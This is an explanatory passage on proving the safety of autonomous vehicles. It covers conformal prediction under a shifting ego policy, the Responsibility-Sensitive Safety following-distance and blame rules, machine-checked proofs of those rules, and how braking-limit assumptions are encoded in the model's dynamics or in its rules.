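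These percentages do not estimate crash rates on real roads. A violation is not necessarily a collision, and other drivers may have caused some of the violations. Li points out that cars in the simulator could not abandon a lane change after starting it, and that allowing this might prevent many violations. The proportions of the three levels come from an experiment on coordination games, not from observations of drivers. The simulations still show that the same ego policy can have a perfect record against one traffic model and fail frequently against another, even when the road and the physics stay the same. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) extends this kind of test to networks of junctions without traffic lights.

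### Predictors learned from data

Engineers can fit a predictor to recordings of traffic instead of writing down how drivers reason. The predictor uses the recent positions of nearby road users to predict their likely future positions. Li prefers models built from principles, arguing that public recordings contain too few encounters between several vehicles and that a predictor fitted to one kind of scene does not transfer easily to another.

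Formal methods can verify some learned predictors. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes GRIT, which infers where a driver is heading using decision trees learned from recorded trajectories. Its developers translated the trees into logic and used automated solvers to check them against stated properties. Such a check establishes how the predictor responds to its inputs, but its accuracy about drivers still has to be tested by experiment.

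Similar questions arise about *world models*, the internal representations an AI system uses to predict how its surroundings will change. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that these models usually leave out what a safety argument needs, including operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and a definition of admissible behaviour. The paper also draws on causality research to distinguish predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. For example, a model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions without representing how a loss of visibility affects safety.

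For a predictor of other drivers, one of those conditions is the ego vehicle's own policy.

### When the ego policy changes what others do

An example with invented numbers shows how this causes trouble. An automated car joins a motorway from a slip road and needs a driver in the main lane to leave it room. Its engineers record many merges under a cautious policy that uses only gaps of 50 metres or more. The other driver fails to leave room in 2 per cent of these merges, so a predictor fitted to the recordings estimates a 2 per cent chance of conflict.

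The engineers then install a planner that merges whenever the predicted chance of a conflict is below 5 per cent. It starts using 20-metre gaps as well, in which drivers fail to leave room 20 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of merges now use the short gaps, the overall rate of conflict is

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%

This is more than six times the prediction, although the predictor described the recorded merges correctly. The planner has come to rely on other drivers giving way in situations where they often don't. Adding gap length as an input would not have prevented this, because the original recordings contain no short gaps.

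If the engineers refit the predictor to the new recordings, it gives 12.8 per cent for every merge, and the planner rejects even the long gaps, where the true figure is still 2 per cent. If they go back to the cautious policy and record again, the estimate returns to 2 per cent and the planner accepts the short gaps again.

A planner can also rely more directly on how other drivers react. If the planner's model assumes that a driver always brakes when someone cuts in, cutting in is often the fastest plan, and the predicted outcomes include no crash to count against it. Li simulated forced merges in which the ego vehicle merged ahead of a level-1 car but behind a level-2 car. Merging ahead is safe only if the ego vehicle has judged the other driver correctly.

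The right policy depends on how other agents behave, and their behaviour depends on the policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers fitted the model to and the data the system later encounters. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call the shift *endogenous* when a change in the ego agent's controller causes it.

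### Bounding a predictor's errors

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a bound on its next one. For a pedestrian near a car, it works as follows:

1. The engineers set aside N recordings that they did not use to fit the predictor.
2. They give each recording a score, which is the greatest distance at any moment between the predicted and the actual path.
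3. They choose an acceptable probability of failure, α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, becomes the radius r.
4. The planner treats the pedestrian as if they could be anywhere within r of each predicted position, and keeps its usual safety margin from all those places.

With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, the radius r is the 90th smallest score. A new encounter adds a 100th score. If the new encounter is no different in kind from the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the pedestrian stays within r of the predicted path throughout the encounter.

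The argument requires no theory of how pedestrians move, and it works for any predictor because a poor one only produces a larger radius. The old and new encounters must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with encounters in which the car accelerates.

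The 90 per cent is also an average over possible sets of recordings, and engineers who calibrate only once may have an unrepresentative set. A stricter version allows a separate probability δ of drawing such a set. With 1,000 recordings, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use takes the 939th smallest score, whereas the basic method takes the 901st.

### Calibrating for agents that react

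Binny and Dixit measured what happens when the other agents react, using simulations in which vehicles on crossing paths tried to reach their goals without colliding. They compared calibrating the radius once with calibrating it repeatedly. In repeated calibration, the ego agent drives with the current radius, collects new data, computes a new radius and adjusts the current one part of the way towards it. A third method also retrains the predictor each time. A "miss" is a prediction whose error exceeds the radius, and a run succeeds if the ego agent reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurs.

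| Agents | Method | Misses allowed | Misses observed | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Single calibration | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated calibration | 15% | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 3 | Single calibration | 10% | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated calibration | 10% | 11.03% | 1% | 87.5% |
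| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

The radius from the single calibration was too large with two agents, and some runs ended in deadlock. It was far too small with three agents that all used calibrated margins. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a reaction they have ignored will make the system safer, or that it will make it more dangerous.

Engineers repeat the calibration to reach a *fixed point*, a radius that produces data from which they would calculate the same radius again. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if changing the radius alters the others' behaviour only slightly, so that each round's correction is smaller than the last. Their probabilistic guarantee applies at the fixed point. With three agents and no retraining, the radius settled after four rounds but began to change again when they ran more, and the observed misses slightly exceeded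 the limit.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee in every round, including those before convergence. They begin with a radius large enough to be safe from the start, which the method has to assume. After each round they calibrate on the new data to get a radius q that is valid for the policy just used. They then add an allowance for how far the next policy could change the others' paths:

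new radius ≥ q + β × (largest change in the ego agent's actions)

The constant β limits how strongly the others react. The next policy depends on the new radius, so the new radius appears on both sides of the inequality. For many planners there is a simple solution that uses a single number κ, which limits how far the others' paths can shift for each metre of change in the radius. In a simulation with six quadcopters, the researchers began with a radius of 8 metres and set κ to 0.6. The first calibration gave about 1.31 metres. The smallest radius that satisfies the condition is then

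(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 3.82 metres

By the fifth update, the radius had shrunk to about 1 metre. The researchers' convergence theorem did not guarantee this, because it requires κ to be below one third.

They also simulated a car and a pedestrian who steps away from it, and deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the radius in 90 per cent of runs. When they never updated the calibration, the figure fell almost to zero. When they recalibrated repeatedly but without the allowance, it also fell almost to zero in early rounds, then recovered. The full method met the target throughout. A pedestrian can leave the predicted region without being hit, particularly when moving away from the car.

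The quadcopter test shows that difference clearly, because no method had a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other aircraft, which had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every aircraft did the same. A test with such cooperative aircraft cannot show whether a method would protect the ego agent from less cooperative ones.

The constant β reintroduces the kind of behavioural assumption that conformal prediction seemed to avoid. The proof requires that other agents' motion change by no more than a fixed multiple of any change in the ego agent's motion. A driver deciding whether to yield may violate this, because a slightly smaller gap can change the decision and send the car along a completely different path. The researchers describe how to estimate β from data, but their theoretical guarantee relies on a true upper bound.

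Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the ego policy. *When Environments Shift* (2026) distinguishes the distribution that engineers can sample in advance from the unknown one that the vehicle meets in use. It attributes possible differences between the two to traffic density, visibility, social norms and interactions between agents, and uses robust conformal prediction to allow for these differences.

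### What the probability covers

For the next policy in the sequence, the theorem of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues has this form:

P(calibration data) { P(new run) { no safety violation } ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ

With the settings used, there is at least a 95 per cent chance, over the draw of calibration data, that at least 90 per cent of new runs are safe. This guarantee requires that the new runs come from the distribution that the new policy produces, that the limit on reactions holds, and that the planner can find a plan that respects the radius.

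A 90 per cent guarantee allows one run in ten to be unsafe and does not limit how badly that run may go. The rate applies across all runs, so safety may be below 90 per cent for some kinds of people. If 5 per cent of pedestrians run across the road, the guarantee can hold even if the predicted region never contains a runner. It also does not protect against someone who sets out to cause a crash unless such people appear in the distribution, and even then runs involving them may be among the permitted failures.

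A smaller α requires more data. In the basic method, a failure probability of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recordings, because with fewer the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list and the radius is infinite. The recordings must also be exchangeable with future encounters, so if engineers change the ego policy, they must either collect new recordings or assume a limit on how much people react.

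## Rules for the ego vehicle: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Like conformal prediction, a purely statistical safety case for a driverless car needs more data as the permitted failure rate falls, but on a far larger scale. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving and assume society will expect machines to achieve a rate a thousand times lower. Showing that a car meets this standard takes about a billion hours of driving, or roughly thirty billion miles. Other drivers may react differently to a new version of the software, so engineers would have to repeat the test after every update.

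Shorter tests can easily mislead. If a car has an accident with probability p in any hour, the chance that it completes 1/p hours without one is (1 − p)^(1/p), which is about 37 per cent for very small p. A car that averages one accident every 100 million hours, ten times a target rate of one per billion hours, could therefore complete 100 million hours without an accident. Simulation does not remove the problem, because a simulator validated for one driving policy may be inaccurate for another.

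### From no accidents to no blame

A proof from a model requires less data, but it cannot guarantee that a car surrounded by traffic will have no accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that people do not hold one another to that standard. In most crashes one driver is at fault, and a driver who is hit from the side while staying in lane is not to blame. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, though it may be involved in one.

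RSS turns several common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers should keep far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly, leave room for cars alongside, and take care where they cannot see. They should also respect right of way, which is "given, not taken". If another car runs a red light and the ego vehicle has time to stop, the ego vehicle must stop, even though its light is green. Otherwise it shares responsibility for any resulting crash. The researchers say they are formalising common-sense judgements about responsibility, not the law. They want people to agree whenever the self-driving car is blameless under the model, and they accept that the car may be held responsible in unclear cases.

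### The minimum following distance

Consider a rear car travelling at speed v and a front car travelling at speed w in the same lane. The distance along the road between them, which RSS calls longitudinal, depends on four constants:

- ρ is the rear car's response time
- A is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b is the braking rate that the rear car guarantees afterwards
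- B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The distance is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision even in the worst case these constants allow. In the worst case, the front car brakes at B until it stops, while the rear car accelerates at A for ρ seconds and then brakes at b.

The rear car would travel vρ during the response time if its speed stayed the same. Accelerating adds ½Aρ² and leaves the car moving at v + Aρ. Braking from this higher speed takes a further (v + Aρ)²/(2b). Meanwhile, the front car travels w²/(2B) before it stops, which is the shortest stopping distance that the rules allow it. The rear car can use this extra road, so the minimum safe distance is

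d_min = max(0, vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

The maximum with zero covers a front car so much faster than the rear car that the rest of the formula is negative.

The first three terms are the same as in the threshold for a car approaching a stop line, with ρ in place of T. Only the final term is new, and it disappears if the front car is stationary. The required distance increases if the rear car responds more slowly or accelerates harder, or if the front car brakes harder, and decreases if the rear car's guaranteed braking is stronger.

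If two cars approach each other in the same lane, neither car's motion gives the other more room to stop. The minimum distance is therefore the sum of six terms, three for each car.

### Dangerous situations and the blame time

Cars in neighbouring lanes often travel side by side, with no longitudinal distance between them. RSS therefore also defines a safe *lateral* distance, measured across the road. In the worst case it considers, the cars accelerate sideways towards each other for ρ seconds, then each brakes laterally at a guaranteed rate until it stops moving sideways. A small margin μ must still separate them.

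Two cars collide only if they overlap both along the road and across it. A situation is therefore *dangerous* only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. The *blame time* is the moment when the current dangerous period began. A later version of the paper renames it the "Danger Threshold time".

The drivers' required response depends on which distance was still safe just before the blame time. If a car gradually closes on the one in front in the same lane, the lateral distance was already too short and the longitudinal distance was still safe. If a car in the next lane moves over a few metres ahead of the ego vehicle, the longitudinal distance was already too short and only the lateral distance was safe.

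### The proper response

The *proper response* is the behaviour that RSS requires during a dangerous period. When the longitudinal distance between two cars going the same way becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than A for the first ρ seconds. After that, it must brake at b or more until the distance is safe again. The front car may do anything except brake harder than B. When the cars are approaching each other, both must brake.

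When the lateral distance between two cars becomes unsafe, both have ρ seconds before they must start to brake their sideways motion towards each other. An ego vehicle holding its lane already complies, but a driver who keeps cutting in does not. Once the other car is in front, RSS still requires the ego vehicle to brake at a set minimum rate, so that the danger does not last.

A car is *responsible* for a collision if it failed to respond properly at any time between the blame time and the impact. An early version of the paper instead assigned blame based on the cars' positions and speeds at the blame time. The rear car was to blame unless another car had just cut in. After an unsafe cut-in, each car was to blame unless it was clearly closer to the centre of the lane than the other and was moving sideways no faster. The later definition depends on how each driver acts once the danger has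 begun, which makes RSS a constraint on policies.

The limits A and B also constrain policies. A driver who exceeds them at a dangerous time becomes responsible for the accident, but a front car that brakes harder than B while the car behind is still at a safe distance breaks no rule.

### Why a compliant rear car does not hit the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the proper response prevents collisions. For two cars going the same way in one lane, the argument runs as follows:

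1. The cars start at a safe distance. No collision can occur while the distance remains safe, because a collision requires the gap to fall below zero and the minimum safe distance is never negative.
2. Suppose the distance becomes too short. At the blame time it was exactly at the limit, so there was still enough room for the worst case.
3. From then on, the rear car follows the proper response. At every moment it is going no faster than in the worst case, so it has travelled no further.
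4. The front car keeps to its braking limit. At every moment it is going at least as fast as in the worst case, so it has travelled at least as far. The real gap is therefore never smaller than the worst-case gap.
5. The worst-case gap never falls below zero. If B is at least as large as b, the front car loses speed at least as quickly as the rear car. The gap may grow at first, but once it begins to shrink it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. It is therefore smallest either at the blame time or at the end, and the formula for d_min ensures that it is not negative at either.
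6. The dangerous period ends when the distance becomes safe again, and the same argument applies to the next one. If the distance never becomes safe again, both cars eventually stop without touching.

The proof only requires the front car to respect its braking limit during dangerous periods. It also lets the rear car's software check the current distance and ignore what might happen far in the future.

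The ego vehicle applies these rules separately to each of its neighbours. Every proper response limits the ego vehicle's motion along or across its own lane, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that responses to different neighbours cannot conflict. For example, the ego vehicle may have to brake at b or more because of the car in front, but no harder than B because of the car behind. It can do both as long as b is no larger than B.

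### No collisions and no blame

RSS supports two theorems. Under the "utopia" theorem, no collisions occur if everyone on the road responds properly. Under the no-blame theorem, a single compliant car is never responsible for an accident, however others behave.

The no-blame theorem does not depend on how other agents behave, but it follows directly from the definition of responsibility and remains true even if a compliant ego vehicle runs into a front car that brakes harder than B. It becomes informative when combined with the pairwise result that two cars do not collide if they can see each other and both respond properly. By the contrapositive, if two cars that can see each other do collide, at least one of them did not respond properly. If the ego vehicle's records show that it responded properly, the fault lies with the other car. Whether this is enough for a safety claim is disputed.

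The reverse argument can fail when road users are hidden from one another. A cautious driver might allow for a stationary car hidden just in front of the car ahead. At 30 m/s this would require a gap of about 45 metres, even for a car that brakes at 10 m/s², and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers often keep much less. RSS therefore lets the ego vehicle assume that hidden road users keep to reasonable speeds, and rule out hidden situations that could arise only if someone had broken the rules.

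Suppose the car ahead swerves around a stationary car at the last moment. The ego vehicle kept a safe distance from the car ahead, but it now has too little room to stop and another car prevents it from swerving, so it hits the stationary car. Both cars in the collision followed the rules. The driver who swerved broke them by coming too close to the stationary car, but was not part of the collision. The researchers acknowledge that nobody may be clearly responsible for such an accident.

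They prove that the utopia theorem still holds, this time by induction on the distance between road users. Two that are almost touching must be able to see each other. If two that are further apart fail to respond to each other, a third must be hiding them from each other, and it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The third responds properly to both, so neither of the outer two can ignore the other on the grounds that only a breach of the rules could have put it there. Each therefore has to behave as if it could see the other. The proof as written covers only road users hidden by other road users. At a corner hidden by a building, the argument has to rely on everyone keeping to the speeds that RSS treats as reasonable there.

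### Pedestrians

RSS applies the same definitions to pedestrians, with different constants and a different model of their movement. On a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing still might set off in any direction. They assume a response time of half a second and limit the person's acceleration and braking to 2 m/s², so the person could cover 25 centimetres while speeding up to 1 m/s and another 25 centimetres while stopping.

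The resulting 50-centimetre rule requires that if the ego vehicle accelerated for its response time and then braked, it would stay at least 50 centimetres from her. The car's stopping distance is added to this margin, so a fast car may not drive up to half a metre from someone standing in its path.

Half a metre is enough only if the pedestrian also stops. RSS limits how sharply pedestrians may turn, and in an emergency they are supposed to slow down in a straight line after their response time. The acceleration limit is fairly generous for a person on foot, and the paper mentions an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt. Stopping within 25 centimetres depends more on attention. Engineers cannot program pedestrians to comply, and a toddler or someone looking at a phone might keep walking.

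A vehicle's duties also depend on who has priority. Pedestrians have priority in a typical residential street, so vehicles must yield. On a road with a pavement, drivers may assume that people on the pavement will not suddenly run out. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light while an approaching car is still a safe distance away, the car must brake. If the car is already too close and hits the pedestrian, it is not responsible.

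For a person running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres. A car that enters the runner's path further away than this is not responsible if the runner fails to stop and collides with it. But the formula for the following distance, with the same half-second response and limits of 2 m/s², gives only about 5 metres. The larger figure is more conservative, but it does not follow from the paper's stated constants.

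The early version of the paper placed more responsibility on drivers. The car was to blame for hitting a pedestrian unless the car had stopped completely, the pedestrian ran into its side, or the pedestrian was moving faster than a set limit. In the later version, the pedestrian also has a proper response and can be responsible for failing to perform it.

### A machine-checked proof

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to check the longitudinal part of RSS. They modelled two cars in one lane, in one case travelling in the same direction and in the other towards each other. At each decision, the program compares the gap with the safe distance. If the gap is long enough, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. Otherwise they must perform the proper response. The next decision follows within time ρ.

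When the cars travel in the same direction, the proof depends on this invariant, where x is the rear car's position and y is the front car's:

x + v²/(2b) ≤ y + w²/(2B)

The left side is where the rear car would stop if it braked at b, and the right side is where the front car would stop if it braked at B. This is the invariant from the stopping example, with the front car's stopping point in place of the fixed line. For oncoming cars, the invariant requires that both cars could stop before meeting if they braked at b. Strauss and Mitsch proved that no collision occurs in either case.

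They also proved that the safe distances are *optimal*, meaning that if the cars start even slightly closer together, they can collide while both keep to their limits. The optimal distance depends on those limits, so if B is harder braking than drivers ever use, the distance will still be longer than traffic needs.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for drivers. Strauss and Mitsch wrote the expected behaviour of both cars into the dynamics of their model, so their theorem covers only runs in which both cars comply. The model does not represent blame, and its front car never brakes harder than B.

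They leave the lateral rules for future work. They could treat the two driving directions separately because a car has to stop before it can reverse, but a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping. The machine-checked theorems also do not cover junctions, pedestrians or hidden road users.

The proof covers many controllers, since a car at a safe distance may choose any allowed acceleration. Strauss and Mitsch show how to select one controller, prove that it makes only permitted choices, and translate it into Python without losing the safety result, though the translation treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. They also derive runtime monitors from the model. In one simulated test, a faulty rear car accelerated for one step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented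 the crash.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, described in *The Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee et al., 2019), also constrains what drivers may do when they come too close to each other. Each road user has a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop while staying in lane. Its claimed set is the region of space and time it would cover during this procedure. A situation is unsafe when two claimed sets overlap. The safety potential measures how serious the overlap is, and each road user must choose an action that reduces this potential at least as much as the safety procedure would. If everyone does this, collisions do not occur.

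RSS comes close to this method on roads without lanes. For a car park, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare all the paths that each vehicle could take while braking, and one way for the distance to be safe is for none of these paths to collide. On ordinary roads, RSS has separate longitudinal and lateral rules, whereas the Safety Force Field uses the overlap of claimed sets throughout. RSS also explicitly defines who is responsible for a collision. In both systems, the guarantee that nobody collides depends on other road users also behaving as the system requires.

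### When the planner is outside the vehicle

The response time ρ covers everything between a sensor detecting a hazard and the car reacting to it, so it changes if some of the computing takes place elsewhere. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers a car that can send its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a wireless network. This saves computing power and energy on board but adds a delay. The simulations used response times of 0.319 seconds for the on-board planner and 0.450 seconds for the remote one. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2.6 metres in the extra 0.131 seconds.

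Switching back to the on-board planner also takes about 0.054 seconds if the car has prepared for it. The researchers therefore add a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous. While the remote planner is in use, the car checks the RSS distances against two response times, 0.450 seconds and the 0.373 seconds it needs to switch back and respond locally.

| State | Safe with a 0.450 s response? | Safe with a 0.373 s response? | What the car does |
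|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Uses the remote planner |
| Guarded | No | Yes | Uses the remote planner and prepares the on-board one |
| Dangerous | No | No | Switches to the on-board planner and performs the proper response |

Dehler and colleagues compared this method with two of their earlier systems in four two-lane scenarios and two junction scenarios. The car used the remote planner less, but spent much less of that time in situations that RSS classifies as dangerous. This shows that the car followed the extended rules, since the same rules controlled the switching and measured its success. They did not report whether the method prevented any collisions.

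They also drove a real car on two routes in Ulm while a second vehicle deliberately created dangerous situations. Over eight drives, the guarded state avoided seven unnecessary switches because the situation became safe again. The situation became dangerous ten times, six after a guarded period and four without one. In those four cases the switch was unprepared, and an unprepared switch took about 0.096 seconds in simulation, longer than the 0.054 seconds the check allows for.

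The response times are a weaker point. In the proof of RSS, ρ is a maximum, but Dehler and colleagues chose the value that 99 per cent of their simulated responses did not exceed. They calculate that a system running ten times a second would exceed it about once every ten seconds, and consider this sufficient because the next cycle begins a tenth of a second later and will very likely be on time. That reasoning works for isolated delays, but they also note that heavy traffic can slow the software, so several late responses could occur in succession when other vehicles are close.

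## The same braking limit placed in the dynamics and in the rules

In RSS, the front car's braking limit is a rule that a real driver might break, whereas Strauss and Mitsch wrote it into the dynamics of their model. A proof excludes the same collisions either way, but the placement affects which other questions engineers can use the model to answer.

### One theorem in two forms

Suppose again that the ego vehicle is following another car in a single lane. The letters T and A stood for a time and an acceleration in earlier formulas, but here they are sets:

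- T is the set of all physically possible trajectories in which the ego vehicle follows its policy
- A is the set of trajectories in which the front car keeps to the assumed braking limit
- S is the set of trajectories without a collision.

A dynamics encoding removes every trajectory outside A from the model, so the proof establishes that

T ∩ A ⊆ S.

A policy-constraint encoding keeps all of T. Its proof establishes that each trajectory either has no collision or contains a breach of the limit. Writing Aᶜ for everything outside A, this is

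T ⊆ S ∪ Aᶜ.

Each statement implies the other. Suppose the first is true, and take any trajectory in T. If it is in A, it is in S by the first statement. Otherwise, it is in Aᶜ. Conversely, suppose the second is true, and take any trajectory in both T and A. By the second statement it is in S or Aᶜ, and since it is in A, it must be in S.

Both statements therefore mean that no trajectory in T that keeps to the limit ends in a collision. Equivalently, every trajectory in T that ends in a collision breaks the limit.

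The logic that Strauss and Mitsch use contains a small version of this equivalence. Inside a model, the test `?(a ≥ −8)` discards every run in which the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s². Proving that all remaining runs are safe is the same as removing the test from the model and proving "if a ≥ −8, then all runs are safe".

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, makes a similar observation about a less likely hazard, a comet that hits the front car and stops it dead. His proof for two cars in a lane ignores this possibility. He calls the exclusion logically parallel to a rule against cutting in recklessly, because in both cases the ego vehicle is not responsible for the resulting crash. The proof is the same whether the modeller leaves a trajectory out of A because it is illegal or because it is absurdly unlikely.

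### The car-following example in numbers

In this example, both cars are initially travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The ego vehicle has a response time of one second, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it travels 21 metres before braking and another 60.5 metres while braking from 22 m/s, a total of 81.5 metres. The required gap is this distance minus the shortest distance in which the front car is assumed to stop.

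| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Front car's stopping distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 48.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 56.5 m |
| None (it can stop instantly) | 0 m | 81.5 m |

The distance also depends on the response time. Hasuo quotes example values of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² with a response time of 0.3 seconds, which would reduce the 56.5 metres to about 34.

Suppose the engineers assume a limit of 6 m/s², so the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 48.2 metres, but the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The front car stops after 25 metres, leaving the ego vehicle 73.2 metres to stop in. The ego vehicle needs 81.5 metres in the worst case, so it reaches the front car 8.3 metres before it would have stopped and hits it at √(2 × 4 × 8.33), or about 8.2 m/s (29 km/h).

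Both proofs remain valid, because this trajectory lies outside A.

The size of the error in the limit determines how bad the crash can be. If the engineers assume a limit of B and the front car, travelling at w, brakes at a harder rate B′, the worst-case impact speed is

w √(b(1/B − 1/B′))

where b is the ego vehicle's own braking rate. The formula applies when the ego vehicle starts at the minimum gap and the front car has stopped before the impact. The ego vehicle's speed and response time cancel out, because the required gap already allows for them. With an assumed limit of 6, the impact speed is about 10.3 m/s if the front car brakes at 10, and 16.3 m/s if it stops instantly.

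Violating the braking limit does not always cause a collision. If the ego vehicle holds a steady speed during its response time instead of accelerating, it stops in only 70 metres, about three metres behind the front car.

### What the ego vehicle does after a breach

In the example, 4 m/s² is the minimum braking rate that the ego vehicle guarantees. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Suppose the ego vehicle can also brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. One controller always brakes at 4 m/s², while another switches to 8 m/s² when it calculates that 4 m/s² will not be enough.

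In the crash above, the second controller can wait until about 3.6 seconds after the front car began to brake, more than a second after the front car stopped, and still avoid hitting it. Yet T ∩ A ⊆ S and the equivalent statement about breaches are true for both controllers, so neither theorem gives the engineers a reason to prefer the controller that avoids the crash.

Telling the controllers apart requires a model in which the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and a further property to check, such as a maximum impact speed. If the dynamics limit the front car's braking to 6 m/s², the model contains no run in which the car exceeds that limit, so any claim about what the ego vehicle does after a breach is trivially true, including the claim that it accelerates.

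RSS includes a duty of this kind. One of its five common-sense rules, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list them, is that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. Engineers can state and check this rule only in a model that includes the other driver's mistakes. They also have to state it as a separate requirement and prove that the controller meets it, because the controller that always brakes at 4 satisfies T ⊆ S ∪ Aᶜ even in that model.

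Strauss and Mitsch's runtime monitor checks the acceleration of both the front and rear cars, so it would raise an alarm if the front car braked too hard. The alarm would signal to the ego vehicle that the theorem no longer applied, but the vehicle's response would have to be specified outside the model.

### Limits that depend on the ego vehicle

RSS limits the front car's braking only while the gap is dangerous. Suppose the limit is 6 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for one second. This violates the rule if the ego vehicle is 48.2 metres behind, because the gap becomes dangerous at once, but not if it is 100 metres behind, because the gap then stays safe throughout that second.

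The two encodings are still equivalent, because A can be any set of joint trajectories. But whether a trajectory belongs to A now depends partly on the ego vehicle. The front driver can't tell from their own braking alone whether they are complying, and a change to the ego policy can make braking that used to comply violate the assumption. In more extreme cases, a controller can satisfy the theorem without avoiding collisions, by making others break the assumption.

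Moving a limit from the rules into the dynamics may also change the limit. In Strauss and Mitsch's model, the limit applies all the time, even when the gap is safe. Their cars make decisions up to ρ seconds apart, and a safe gap can become dangerous between decisions, so the front car has to keep to its limit then too. This makes their set A smaller than the one in RSS, so their theorem covers fewer trajectories. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) describes another proof about two cars in one lane, but in discrete time steps, where a trajectory is a sequence of positions instead of a continuous path. Two such theorems are equivalent only if T, A and S are the same in both.

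Omitting a minus sign can greatly change A. Strauss and Mitsch explain that when the gap is too short, the front car may do anything except brake harder than its limit B. Their printed formula instead requires its acceleration to be at least +B, so a moving front car would have to speed up sharply. This is almost certainly a misprint, because their theorem that the safe distance is optimal would otherwise be false. Under the printed formula, with B = 8 m/s² and the other values above, cars starting just under 56.5 metres apart would never come within 47 metres of each other. The safety theorem would still be true with the wrong sign, so proving that a slightly shorter gap leads to a crash is a useful check that the dynamics have not accidentally excluded the dangerous cases.

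### From a broken limit to a driver at fault

"Any collision implies a broken limit" does not specify when the limit was broken. Suppose a software fault makes the ego vehicle run into the front car, and a second later the front car brakes at 12 m/s². The complete trajectory contains both a collision and a breach, so it is consistent with T ⊆ S ∪ Aᶜ, even though the breach did not cause the crash.

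The remedy is to state the theorem for every moment t: if the front car has kept to its limit up to t, there has been no collision up to t. Strauss and Mitsch's theorem has this form because a run of their model may end at any time, so the proof has to cover runs that end at the moment of impact.

The contrapositive still allows the breach to have happened an hour before the crash, whereas RSS counts only what a driver does between the blame time and the impact. For two cars in one lane, Strauss and Mitsch's theorem justifies this restriction. The theorem holds from any starting state with a safe gap, so we can apply it from the last moment when the gap was safe. The breach must therefore fall within the dangerous period.

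The breach puts one of the two drivers at fault only if every part of the assumption is a rule for one of them. If a comet stops the front car, the trajectory leaves A but nobody is responsible. Or a third driver may be the one who broke the rule. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that proofs based on RSS generally require constraints on all traffic participants, not only the ego vehicle.

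The error may also lie in T. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a change in the environment can make a situation unsafe even though every vehicle was following the RSS rules. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps the full 56.5 metres and the front car brakes at the permitted 8 m/s², but the ego vehicle is on ice and can brake at only 3 m/s², so it hits the front car at 11 m/s. This trajectory is in A, because the front car kept to its limit, but it is not in T, because the engineers assumed that the ego vehicle could always brake at 4 m/s². Neither form of the theorem covers it. The paper proposes a new distance equation for cases that the original analysis left out, but adds that people are unlikely to want a car that always keeps the distance needed on an icy hill.

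### Roohi and colleagues' five problems

Roohi and colleagues set out to remove such ambiguities from RSS by defining the dynamics and the policy separately. They start with a *position signal*, a function that gives the position of every car at every moment. A second function, the *delay signal*, gives the age of each car's information about itself and the others, up to a maximum of ρ seconds. They calculate the safe distances, the dangerous periods and the blame times from these two signals, and define the policy as a condition on the results.

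They then pose five problems about any finite number of cars on a straight road:

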